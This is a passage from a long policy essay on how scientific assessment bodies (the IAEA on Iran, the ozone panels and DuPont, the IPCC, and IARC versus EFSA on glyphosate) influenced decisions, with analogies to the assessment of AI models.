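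The agency can keep its technical work separate from governments' votes, and mostly does. In 2003 its finding weakened the case for invading Iraq, but the invasion went ahead. There is also no good evidence that the Board's 2025 finding caused Israel's attack on Iran. UN Geneva (2025) reported rumors of an imminent Israeli attack on the day of the vote, and a large air campaign has to be planned well in advance. The resolution may still have made the attack easier to justify, though that effect is harder to measure. Anyone who holds the agency responsible for this has to explain what it should have done when Iran failed to answer its questions. Staying silent to avoid helping Israel would also have been a political decision.

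The separation is weaker for the information that inspectors collect. A map of a country's nuclear sites is useful for both verification and bombing. In November 2026 Iran reminded the agency of its duty of confidentiality, citing an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. Press reports in 1999 had already revealed that American intelligence used a different UN inspection team in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam's government. Iran had obstructed inspectors for years before anyone bombed it, so fear of attack cannot excuse all its secrecy, but the attacks gave it a much better argument for continuing to withhold information.

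The agency is particularly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared just before the war. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency said its concern was growing because no inspector had ever visited the plant. Inspectors were due to go on June 13, 2025, but called off the trip when the bombing started. They still do not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

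## The scientific assessments of ozone loss and climate change

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, provide a closer precedent for how a company responds when scientists find that its product is dangerous. We can learn little about this from the histories of WHO and the IAEA, because both report to governments. On March 15, 1988, an international panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making them. Climate scientists have since produced assessments at least as careful, but companies and governments have done much less in response.

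### From DuPont's pledge to the Montreal Protocol

CFCs hardly react with anything, which makes them safe in a kitchen. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability also lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet light:

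Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

DuPont helped pay for academic research on the theory and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It also promised in a *New York Times* advertisement on June 30, 1975, that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard from ozone loss, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." The wording comes from *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace paper, which also quotes DuPont's chair calling the theory "a load of rubbish" that summer. The pledge was rather like a lab's safety framework, because DuPont named in advance the kind of evidence that would make it stop but kept the right to decide whether that evidence had arrived.

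For more than a decade, DuPont judged that it had not. Some American companies dropped CFCs from their spray cans in 1975, and the United States banned most such uses in 1978. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed further restrictions in 1980, DuPont helped organize an industry alliance to oppose them. The science then seemed to shift in DuPont's favor. The National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone, but in 1982 and 1983 it lowered the estimate to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air*, a history of its strategy.

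In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. The next year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. In a September 1986 statement, DuPont still saw no immediate hazard, but it conceded that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth and called for an international limit on emissions. It thought substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years, given an incentive.

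In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC production and consumption by the late 1990s and to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The science was not yet settled. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that when the protocol was signed, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss outside Antarctica, and most scientists still regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly.

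### Three weeks in March 1988

In February 1988, three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. DuPont's chair, Richard Heckert, refused on March 4. He wrote that the company stood by its 1975 commitment, but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions."

The Ozone Trends Panel published its findings eleven days later. NASA had set it up in October 1986 with two other US agencies and two UN bodies, and more than 100 scientists took part. They reanalyzed nearly all the ground and satellite measurements rather than just reviewing published papers. They first subtracted the natural effects on ozone of the solar cycle and of a shift in tropical winds roughly every two years. From 1969 to 1986, average ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7% to 3.0%. In winter it had fallen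 by 2.3% to 6.2%, while most models had predicted only 0.8% to 2.0%.

The panel also rejected a more alarming claim by some scientists, based on satellite data, that the world was losing about 1% of its ozone every year. It found that they had made unjustified assumptions about how fast a part of the instruments was wearing out. The panel held man-made chlorine primarily responsible for the Antarctic hole, but concluded only that CFCs and other gases might explain all or part of the loss farther north.

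McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the report was public, he and Steed recommended that DuPont cut CFC production to almost nothing. Senior managers agreed within days, and on March 24 the company announced that it would phase out CFCs as substitutes became available.

This is unusually good evidence that a finding changed a company's behavior, because DuPont had put its earlier position in writing less than three weeks before, and the cost of substitutes had not changed in the meantime. Whether DuPont was deferring to the assessment is harder to know. McFarland had taken part in it and could judge the data for himself, so the data persuaded him directly. The managers were not atmospheric scientists and had to take somebody's word. They may have trusted the panel or just McFarland.

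They also had reason to think regulators would trust the panel. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont officials expected the findings to speed up the legal timetable, and that a vice president warned that if DuPont did not announce a withdrawal first, other producers would. A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Even if that is true, it may not mean much, because the company had worked out the finances two years earlier.

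### Whether DuPont's deference was cheap

By 1986 CFCs were no longer a very good business. Losing the American spray-can market had left producers with too many factories, and the two main CFCs earned little. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Only a few large companies could make them, and customers would accept the price because the gas was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont had patented a process for the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1980, and quotes the head of DuPont's Freon division in 1988 on "a billion-pound market out there." On this view, DuPont gave up a business it was already prepared to leave.

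The explanation is right about the incentives but exaggerates how ready the substitutes were. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared US patents that mention any of 14 leading CFC substitutes with patents on industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. There were few patents on substitutes before 1987 and no upward trend. The Protocol then increased them by about 400%, or by 135% under a second statistical method. The rise was gradual and began in 1989, whereas companies hiding finished products would probably have rushed to patent them as soon as governments signed. Chemists had known the molecules for decades, but companies still had to test whether they were toxic, learn to manufacture them and redesign equipment around them.

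DuPont promised to stop making CFCs before it knew exactly what would replace them, although it had good reason to expect to do well. In terms of the invented lab's decision, the cost of stopping had already fallen and the expected penalty for continuing had risen, so a modest increase in the estimated danger was enough to change the company's choice. The panel probably determined when DuPont quit, but it might have achieved little if the company had had nothing else to sell.

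DuPont's later conduct supports this reading, because it accepted the science most readily when the science counted against a product it was already replacing. In 1991 it urged the EPA to phase out the old CFCs faster. But it hoped to meet up to 40% of future CFC demand with HCFCs, which also destroy ozone, though much more slowly. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont warned Congress against relying on the alternatives.

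European producers had much the same evidence in 1987 but mostly resisted controls because they still had a large spray-can market to protect. Benedick recalls finding an official European Community negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

The episode fits poorly with the track-record theory. The panel was 17 months old and had no record, and earlier official estimates of ozone loss had swung widely. Expertise fits better, because the panel had done work nobody else had done and had earned some credibility by rejecting the exaggerated satellite trend. Having a DuPont scientist on the panel probably helped too, but a single case cannot show how much.

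### Why industry engineers sit on a Protocol panel

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires governments to reassess its controls at least every four years with advice from expert panels. Of the three current panels, one assesses the state of the ozone layer and another assesses how ozone loss affects health and the environment. The third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, assesses what can replace the harmful chemicals and at what cost.

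The technology panel has about 20 members and five specialist committees for uses such as refrigeration and fire suppression. According to UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, governments nominate and appoint the members, but the members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government or an employer. About half should come from developing countries. The panel works by consensus, must report minority views, admits no observers and does not recommend policy. Governments debate what to do with its reports but do not edit them.

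Many members have come from companies and armed forces that used the chemicals. During the negotiations, industry had insisted that alternatives did not exist, were too expensive or were impractical. An engineer who had replaced a solvent in a working factory could judge these claims more easily than a diplomat or an atmospheric chemist could. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), particularly wanted experts from organizations that had pledged to stop using the chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

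They give the example of halons, fire-extinguishing gases that destroy ozone more efficiently than CFCs. One co-chair of the halon committee ran the US Air Force's halon phase-out, and the other chaired the committee that set American standards for using the gas. The co-chairs found that testing and training, rather than fires, caused 90% of emissions, and organized the research and demonstrations needed to stop both. Other experts showed that water sprinklers could safely protect most electronics. Governments then agreed to end halon production in 1994, two years earlier than for any other ozone-destroying chemical.

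Andersen co-chaired the technology panel for years, so this is an insider's account, but the early halon deadline is a matter of public record. One weakness of the arrangement is that a member whose employer has invested in a substitute will benefit if the panel calls it practical. The Protocol limits the damage by making members disclose their interests and by having a different panel assess how fast ozone is disappearing. Governments have since strengthened the treaty repeatedly, and production of the chemicals it controls has fallen by 99%.

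### How the IPCC writes a report

While preparing for Montreal in 1987, Benedick suggested a similar international body for climate change. Some officials in the Reagan administration who usually opposed environmental regulation liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups feared that it would. Governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988.

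Every five to seven years, the IPCC assesses published research; it does none of its own. Its three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. Governments and organizations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts chooses among them for expertise and a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines, as Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. The authors write successive drafts. Outside experts comment on the first, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Authors must answer every comment, and review editors check that they have done so. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors, who responded to more than 78,000 comments.

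The authors do not vote. Where they disagree or are unsure, they use two scales. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Likelihood is a probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
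| Very unlikely | 0–10% |

These terms make it possible to check the IPCC's record, since at least two thirds of the findings it calls "likely" should turn out to be true. They inform the public less well. In a study by Budescu and colleagues (2009), volunteers who read sentences from IPCC reports typically took "very likely" to mean a probability well below 90%.

Finally, government delegates meet to approve a short summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The authors can refuse any change that conflicts with the full report, which governments accept without editing. The UN AI Panel has no such approval step.

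### The Himalayan glacier error

In 2007 the IPCC wrongly reported a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. Cogley and colleagues (2010), in a letter to *Science*, calculated that this would require the glaciers to melt 25 times as fast as they had in recent decades. The IPCC had taken the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article. An older study had given a date of 2350 for a similar loss, so someone may also have transposed the digits.

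During the review, reviewers asked for better evidence and the Japanese government questioned how certain the claim about the glaciers was, but the authors kept it and the review editors did not make them address the objections. When an Indian government paper disputed the alarm about the glaciers in November 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science." The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. The error had appeared in a regional chapter but, perhaps by luck, not in the summary that governments approved.

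Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its committee, led by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported in August 2010 that the process had worked well overall but needed reform. It found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy and that review editors were not using their authority. It also criticized the 2007 summary on impacts for attaching "high confidence" to statements that were too vague to refute or had little evidence.

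Over the next two years the IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, a procedure for correcting errors, and stricter rules for using sources that had not been peer-reviewed. It also issued new guidance on uncertainty, telling authors to explain the evidence behind each judgment, and created an executive committee that could respond between the panel's infrequent meetings. The reforms address the failures that led to the glacier error, but nobody has counted the smaller errors before and after, so it is hard to tell how much more accurate the reports became.

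Governments went on nominating IPCC authors after the mistake and approved the next set of summaries in 2013 and 2014, though critics cited the mistake for years. Track-record theory, by contrast, predicts that a mistake this conspicuous would reduce deference to the IPCC.

### How past projections have fared

A climate projection combines a theory of how the atmosphere responds to greenhouse gases with a guess about how much gas people will emit. A forecaster can be right about the first and wrong about the second, so *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) tested 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 in two ways. In 10 of the 17, the projected warming over time was consistent with observations. In 14, the projected warming per unit of forcing (the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other influences) was consistent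 with observations.

To illustrate the second test, suppose a model projects 0.3°C of warming a decade, based on forcing growing by 0.6 watts per square meter. Forcing actually grows by 0.4, and the world warms by 0.2°C. The projection was 50% too high, but the model's ratio of warming to forcing, half a degree per watt, was correct. Something like this happened to the best-known early projection, which the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988. Its middle scenario overestimated warming by about half, partly because Hansen did not foresee how far the Montreal Protocol would cut CFCs, which are also greenhouse gases.

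This is a good record for temperature, and outsiders needed decades to check it. Assessments have sometimes underestimated other effects. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) collected cases of this in *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* For example, satellites measured sea level rising by about 3.3 millimeters a year from 1993 to 2006, when the IPCC's best estimate had been about 2. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than most models had predicted. In 2007 the IPCC projected 18 to 59 centimeters of sea-level rise by the 2090s. That range left out any future speedup in ice-sheet flow, which scientists could not yet model, so a hurried reader could easily have mistaken 59 centimeters for the worst case.

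Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists' professional norms cause the bias. Restraint looks objective, and a scientist who raises a false alarm suffers more for it than one who is too cautious. This seems plausible, but the evidence is a set of examples rather than a random sample of findings, and the glacier claim erred in the opposite direction. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the regional findings of the 2007 report and found no errors that undermined the main conclusions, but it noted that the summaries tended to pick out negative effects.

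If the IPCC is generally cautious, its warnings deserve more weight and its reassurances less. A body that warns only on very strong evidence raises few false alarms but misses more real dangers. Ozone scientists also underestimated the danger, since the models behind the Montreal Protocol had not predicted the Antarctic hole or the full extent of winter losses farther north.

### What government approval buys and costs

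A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. In 1995 delegates argued at length, over resistance from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, before agreeing that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on climate. By 2021 all 195 member governments, including major oil exporters, had approved a summary that called human influence on warming "unequivocal." Approval can also make a summary clearer, because delegates ask about sentences they do not understand.

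Governments influence the summary mostly by removing material, since the authors can block false statements but can't make delegates accept true ones. Robert Stavins, who led the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 report, complained that governments deleted almost 75% of the corresponding text in the summary because any delegation could object to a passage it found uncomfortable. Delegates also removed figures that sorted emissions by countries' income. The full chapters kept the material, but far fewer people read them.

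Approval does not oblige governments to act on a finding, or even to welcome it. In October 2018 they approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report and would agree only to "note" it. The United States had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

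The United States has since left the process. On January 7, 2026, the White House listed the IPCC among 66 international organizations from which the country would withdraw. Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified the list as a whole, calling the organizations redundant and mismanaged, among other things (Net Zero Investor's *Trump withdraws US membership of IPCC, UNFCCC*). *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* (Harvey and Schonhardt, 2026) connected the decision to President Trump's views about warming. The IPCC responded that participation is voluntary and open to any UN member, and that work on its next reports was continuing.

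The United States was absent when governments met in Bangkok in late March, and the IPCC faced a budget shortfall, according to Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026). American scientists can still take part through an alliance of universities and scientific societies that includes the American Geophysical Union, so the IPCC keeps much of the American expertise. But it has lost the American government's endorsement, which is a serious loss for a body that had put so much effort into winning governments' agreement.

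Governments acted much more readily on the ozone panels' reports than on the climate reports, even though the ozone panels never asked them to approve the text line by line. Governments can therefore act without such approval, at least when action is affordable. Approval may still be worth having when a finding threatens powerful interests, because governments then have the strongest reasons to disown the finding.

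### Why similar care brought such different action

The quality of the science does not explain the difference between the ozone and climate cases. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on weaker evidence than they had for human-caused warming by 2007, and the IPCC's reports went through more review than the Ozone Trends Panel's.

*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) uses official and academic estimates to compare what the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate would mean for the United States. Montreal was expected to cost about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Kyoto was expected to cost $325 billion and bring only $12 billion in benefits. Both sets of numbers depend on debatable assumptions, and Kyoto was an especially poor bargain for the United States because it placed no limits on China's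 emissions. But the gap is so large that ozone would still be the easier problem even if the estimates were badly wrong.

Maxwell and Briscoe add that the costs of protecting the ozone layer fell on different people than the costs of limiting climate change would. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, and they expected to profit from the substitutes, while millions of customers each paid slightly more for a refrigerator. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions would cost the companies and countries that sell coal, oil and gas a great deal, and the benefits would be spread across the world and over generations. Parties to the Montreal Protocol could also threaten countries outside it with trade restrictions on a few chemicals, but it is much harder to restrict trade in the fuels that supply most of the world's energy.

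Oil companies had their own scientists. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that 63% to 83% of the projections that Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. Exxon nevertheless spent years publicly emphasizing doubts about climate models. DuPont's scientists also agreed with the outside assessment, but DuPont had a more profitable product to sell in place of CFCs. Agreement between an AI lab's own testers and an assessment body is therefore not enough to predict that the lab will hold its model back.

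## The dispute over whether glyphosate causes cancer

The main scientific assessments of ozone loss and climate change largely agreed with one another, so anyone who wanted to reject them had few respected bodies to cite instead. In the dispute over glyphosate, both sides have had several to cite. Glyphosate is the world's most widely used weedkiller and was the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup for decades. In March 2015, WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans." That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded it was unlikely to cause cancer. The two agencies still disagree, and lawsuits over Roundup have cost Monsanto and Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, billions of dollars.

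### How the cancer agency reaches a classification

IARC recruits a new working group for each volume of its assessments. It looks for scientists who have published on the substances under review and have no conflict of interest. Someone with a conflict but indispensable knowledge can join the discussion as an "invited specialist" but takes no part in the evaluation. Under the rules in IARC (2019), the agency publishes the participants' names and declared interests about two months before the meeting, so that outsiders can point out conflicts it has missed. The group meets for about eight days, doesn't release its drafts, and tries to reach a consensus, which need not be unanimous.

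The group grades three kinds of evidence: studies of cancer in people, studies of cancer in animals, and evidence about mechanisms, such as damage to DNA. It then combines the grades. For glyphosate, IARC (2015) reports that 17 experts from 11 countries found

1. "limited" evidence in people, meaning that a causal link to non-Hodgkin lymphoma was credible but chance or bias could also explain the data,
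2. "sufficient" evidence in animals, and
3. "strong" evidence that glyphosate damages DNA.

Limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals are normally enough for Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic." Unlike the IPCC's "very likely," IARC's "probably" has no number attached. The classification describes how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. IARC has also put red meat in Group 2A, and it puts processed meat in Group 1 with tobacco, although tobacco kills far more people.

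### What the other agencies concluded

| Body | Date | Conclusion | Type of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC | March 2015 | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Hazard |
| EFSA | November 2015 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard | Hazard |
| Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues | May 2016 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through diet | Risk |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | December 2017 | Not likely to be carcinogenic to humans | Hazard |
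| European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) | May 2022 | Classification as a carcinogen not justified | Hazard |

IARC has some support from France's medical research institute, INSERM, which found a "moderate presumed link" between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma in 2021, according to *Report paves way for EU to renew glyphosate use* (2023). EFSA's *Glyphosate*, the announcement of its 2015 conclusion, notes that one of the experts from EU member states disagreed.

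### Why hazard and risk explain only part of the disagreement

Suppose that glyphosate raises the chance of non-Hodgkin lymphoma by 40% in people who spray it heavily for years, but has no measurable effect on people who eat traces of it in bread. An American's lifetime chance of getting the disease is about 2%, so there would be 8 extra cases for every 1,000 heavy sprayers and practically none among everyone else. The hazard would be the same for both groups, since glyphosate could cause the disease, but the risk would be much higher for the heavy sprayers.

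When EFSA disagreed with IARC, a report in the Lincoln Daily News offered this distinction as one explanation, and people have repeated it ever since. It explains well the conclusion of the joint FAO/WHO meeting, a panel that the UN's food agency runs with WHO. The panel could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but thought it unlikely to harm people through their food. IARC and the panel could both be right, but the public saw WHO appear to contradict itself. In a 2017 resolution described in IARC (2018), IARC's Governing Council encouraged the two to agree on a standard way of communicating such results.

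The distinction between hazard and risk doesn't explain why EFSA and ECHA disagreed with IARC. EFSA denied that there was a hazard at all, and ECHA doesn't consider how much of a chemical people encounter. In a letter defending its conclusion, EFSA pointed out that EU law takes its definitions of "limited" and "sufficient" evidence from IARC. The European agencies therefore reached the opposite conclusion from IARC on much the same question, using the same definitions.

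IARC is also not always stricter than the EU. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 50 pesticides that both had classified. The classifications matched for 29, the EU's was stricter for 14, and IARC's was stricter for 11. Most of the paper's authors worked for EFSA, but the classifications are public, so readers can check the comparison.

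### Whether to admit unpublished company studies

Regulators make manufacturers test a pesticide on animals before selling it, and for a long time kept the full results confidential. IARC admits only evidence that outsiders can examine. It used some glyphosate studies from Monsanto and other companies because regulators had published detailed summaries of them. But Tarazona and colleagues count five valid company studies, two in mice and three in rats, that the EU used and IARC did not.

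Both policies have drawbacks. IARC's policy discards information from company tests, which are often larger and more standardized than academic ones. But a company study that finds no evidence of cancer should reassure people only to the extent that the company would also have handed over one that did, and people who cannot see the files cannot judge whether it would have.

The five extra studies probably mattered less than EFSA suggested. Both of the extra mouse studies found a statistically significant upward trend in at least one type of tumor. IARC's experts might have found them more worrying than reassuring.

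The two sides have since moved closer together. IARC now invites companies, through regulators, to publish their studies before a meeting, and considers them if outsiders can check the results, the quality of the work and whether the company has reported selectively. After an EU court ruled in 2019 that EFSA had to disclose glyphosate studies, the EU made publication routine and required companies to register new studies before starting them. EFSA's *Glyphosate*, a running history of the case, records that the companies put all their files online for the latest review and that the final assessment ran to about 11,000 pages.

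An AI assessment body would face a harder version of this problem, because labs hold most of the evidence about their own models. It would have little to review under IARC's old policy, and if it followed EFSA's old practice, everyone else would have to trust its conclusions without seeing the evidence. Registering tests in advance would help, because a lab that had announced 30 tests could not quietly report only the 20 that went well. Test records would also be harder to publish than rat studies, because some would help attackers.

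### Four tumors in two hundred mice

The two sides sometimes drew different conclusions from the same study. In one such study, from 1993, four groups of 50 male mice ate glyphosate at daily doses of 0, 100, 300 or 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Four mice developed hemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, all in the highest-dose group.

Suppose glyphosate had no effect. If we compare only the highest-dose group with the untreated mice, the probability that all four cases would fall in the highest-dose group is

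(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.059,

which just misses the usual 5% cutoff. If we use all four groups and ask whether cancer rises with dose, the probability is

(50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.0036,

which looks impressive. IARC relied on trends like this one. The EU's experts gave weight to the lack of a significant difference between pairs of groups. They also noted that 8% was within the range seen in untreated mice, and that other studies did not show the same pattern. In a 2009 study, the cancer appeared in 1 of 51 mice on 810 milligrams and in 2 of 51 untreated mice.

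The trend test uses more of the data, so failing the weaker test is a poor reason to dismiss the tumors. The 2009 result is a much better reason. Chance is also a serious possibility. The EU had four mouse studies and eight rat studies. With two sexes and, say, a dozen types of tumor, that makes 288 trend tests, and about one of them could easily look this striking by chance.

The dose matters too. A dose of 1,000 milligrams per kilogram is 2,000 times the daily intake that EFSA considers acceptable over a lifetime. Some of the other trends appeared only at doses above 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, when the mice were ill in other ways, and the EU's experts thought the illness might have caused the tumors.

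The experts disagreed about the human studies in a similar way. In several studies, researchers had asked lymphoma patients and healthy people about their past use of pesticides, and found more use among the patients. The Agricultural Health Study instead followed more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators, and found no link. EFSA gave this study more weight, partly because it did not depend on sick people's memories. IARC replied that the study had not followed people for long enough, and that all the studies combined still showed a significant association.

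A longer follow-up, published in 2018, again found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Some of its data already existed in 2015. The Genetic Literacy Project, a site critical of IARC, recounts a Reuters report that the working group's chair, Aaron Blair, knew of the data and later said they would have made the classification less likely. IARC's policy of ignoring unpublished evidence keeps it from relying on company data that can't be verified, but in this case it excluded work by government scientists.

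The agencies also judged slightly different things. IARC considered both pure glyphosate and the products people spray, which contain other ingredients. The EU's conclusion covers only glyphosate, and its experts could not rule out that some of the products damage DNA.

### Ties on both sides and the 2025 retraction

Critics of IARC point out that an invited specialist at the 2015 meeting later advised a law firm involved in glyphosate lawsuits. The specialist had no vote but publicly defended the classification. Monsanto's lawyers sent many of the panel's American members broad subpoenas for their documents, according to IARC (2016). The agency advised members about whether to release their drafts, and later complained of "orchestrated actions" to undermine its credibility. Keeping drafts private lets members change their minds freely, but it also made it harder for IARC to answer a later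 charge, which it rejected, that it had edited out findings favorable to glyphosate.

The regulators also faced doubts about their independence. In 2016 the *Guardian* reported that the chair of the joint FAO/WHO panel also helped run an institute that had taken money from Monsanto. A 2019 analysis for members of the European Parliament found that Germany's risk agency, which prepared the first draft of the EU's assessment, had copied long passages from the companies' application. The agency said it adopted such passages only after checking them.

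A more serious problem concerned a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which found no health risk to people and which others cited for decades. In a 2015 email, a Monsanto employee proposed that the company write parts of a new paper for outside experts, who "would just edit & sign their names so to speak," and recalled that it had handled the 2000 review this way (quoted in California Insider). Lawsuits made the company's correspondence public in 2017, but the journal did not retract the review until late 2025. Its reasons included the unclear role of Monsanto's employees and possible undisclosed payments to the authors (Nestle 2026). The journal also objected that the review relied only on Monsanto's unpublished studies and ignored others that were available (U.S. Right to Know, *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*).

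Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its decision. The retraction does not show that glyphosate causes cancer, because regulators can still read the underlying animal studies. The EPA has reviewed more than 6,000 studies and will not rely on the retracted paper in its next assessment, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). But the affair weakens the popular argument that glyphosate is safe because so many reviews agree. As Goldman's guru example suggests, agreement counts for less when the reviewers depend on the same source.

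### Who deferred to whom

Most regulators followed their own scientists. The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate in 2017 and again in 2023, this time until December 2033. In 2017 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to ban it within three years but later gave up because many farmers had no good substitute.

California is the best example of deference to IARC. Its own scientists had concluded in 2007 that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard, but in 2017 the state added it to its list of carcinogens because state law requires it to list what IARC classifies as carcinogens. Voters had passed that law three decades earlier, before anyone knew what IARC would conclude about glyphosate. Federal courts then stopped California from requiring a cancer warning, partly because many other agencies disagreed with IARC.

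Jury verdicts are harder to interpret. In 2018 a California jury awarded $289 million to a school groundskeeper with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and judges later cut the award to about $20 million. Larger verdicts followed, although Bayer also won many trials. The jurors had heard about IARC's classification, but they had also seen Monsanto's embarrassing emails, and they had to decide whether Roundup had caused one person's cancer, which IARC had never assessed.

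Monsanto and Bayer both rejected IARC's finding and welcomed EFSA's. Bayer still agreed in 2020 to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle lawsuits, without admitting fault. The next year it announced that it would remove glyphosate from its American lawn and garden products, saying this was only to limit lawsuits and not because of any safety concern. Bayer made this change without accepting IARC's judgment, but it may have protected some gardeners just as well as if the company had accepted it.

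### The Supreme Court and the quarrel inside the US government

John Durnell of Missouri blamed his cancer on two decades of exposure to Roundup, and won $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Under the ruling, when the EPA has approved a pesticide's label without a cancer warning, federal law bars claims that state law required one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that adding a warning would not have conflicted with federal law (Michigan Public, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026)).

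The justices decided whose judgment controls the label without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer. The ruling cleared the way for a $7.25 billion settlement of thousands of other lawsuits, according to Law360's *Monsanto Wins High Court Fight Over Roundup Cancer Warnings*. In October the Court sent a California man's $28 million award back for reconsideration. Feeley and Wind (2026) caution in *Bayer's Supreme Court Win in Roundup Case No 'Silver Bullet'* that Bayer's troubles are not over.

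The EPA's view was less settled than the ruling might suggest. In 2022 a federal appeals court had thrown out the EPA's conclusion about human health as poorly supported, and the agency is still writing a new one. In September 2026 it agreed with the health department to widen the evidence it would consider, and it expects to finish early in 2027 (Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*).

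US officials disagree about glyphosate. In February President Trump ordered officials to encourage its production, while Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has long argued that it is dangerous. In November scientists at the National Institutes of Health, which Kennedy oversees, released three analyses linking it to cancer (Center for Biological Diversity, *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer*, 2026). Health Nerd (2026) replies in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* that the analyses contain no new data and don't support much of a link.

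New data have not ended the dispute in Europe either. In 2025 Italy's Ramazzini Institute reported leukemia and other cancers in rats, even at doses the EU considers safe. Food Safety Magazine reports that ECHA's experts considered the study and still decided against classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

### Hazard and risk statements about AI

"This model can break into a well-defended network" is a hazard statement. "Releasing this model will cause harm" is a risk statement, and it needs several more facts. A rough version of the calculation is

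extra harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success.

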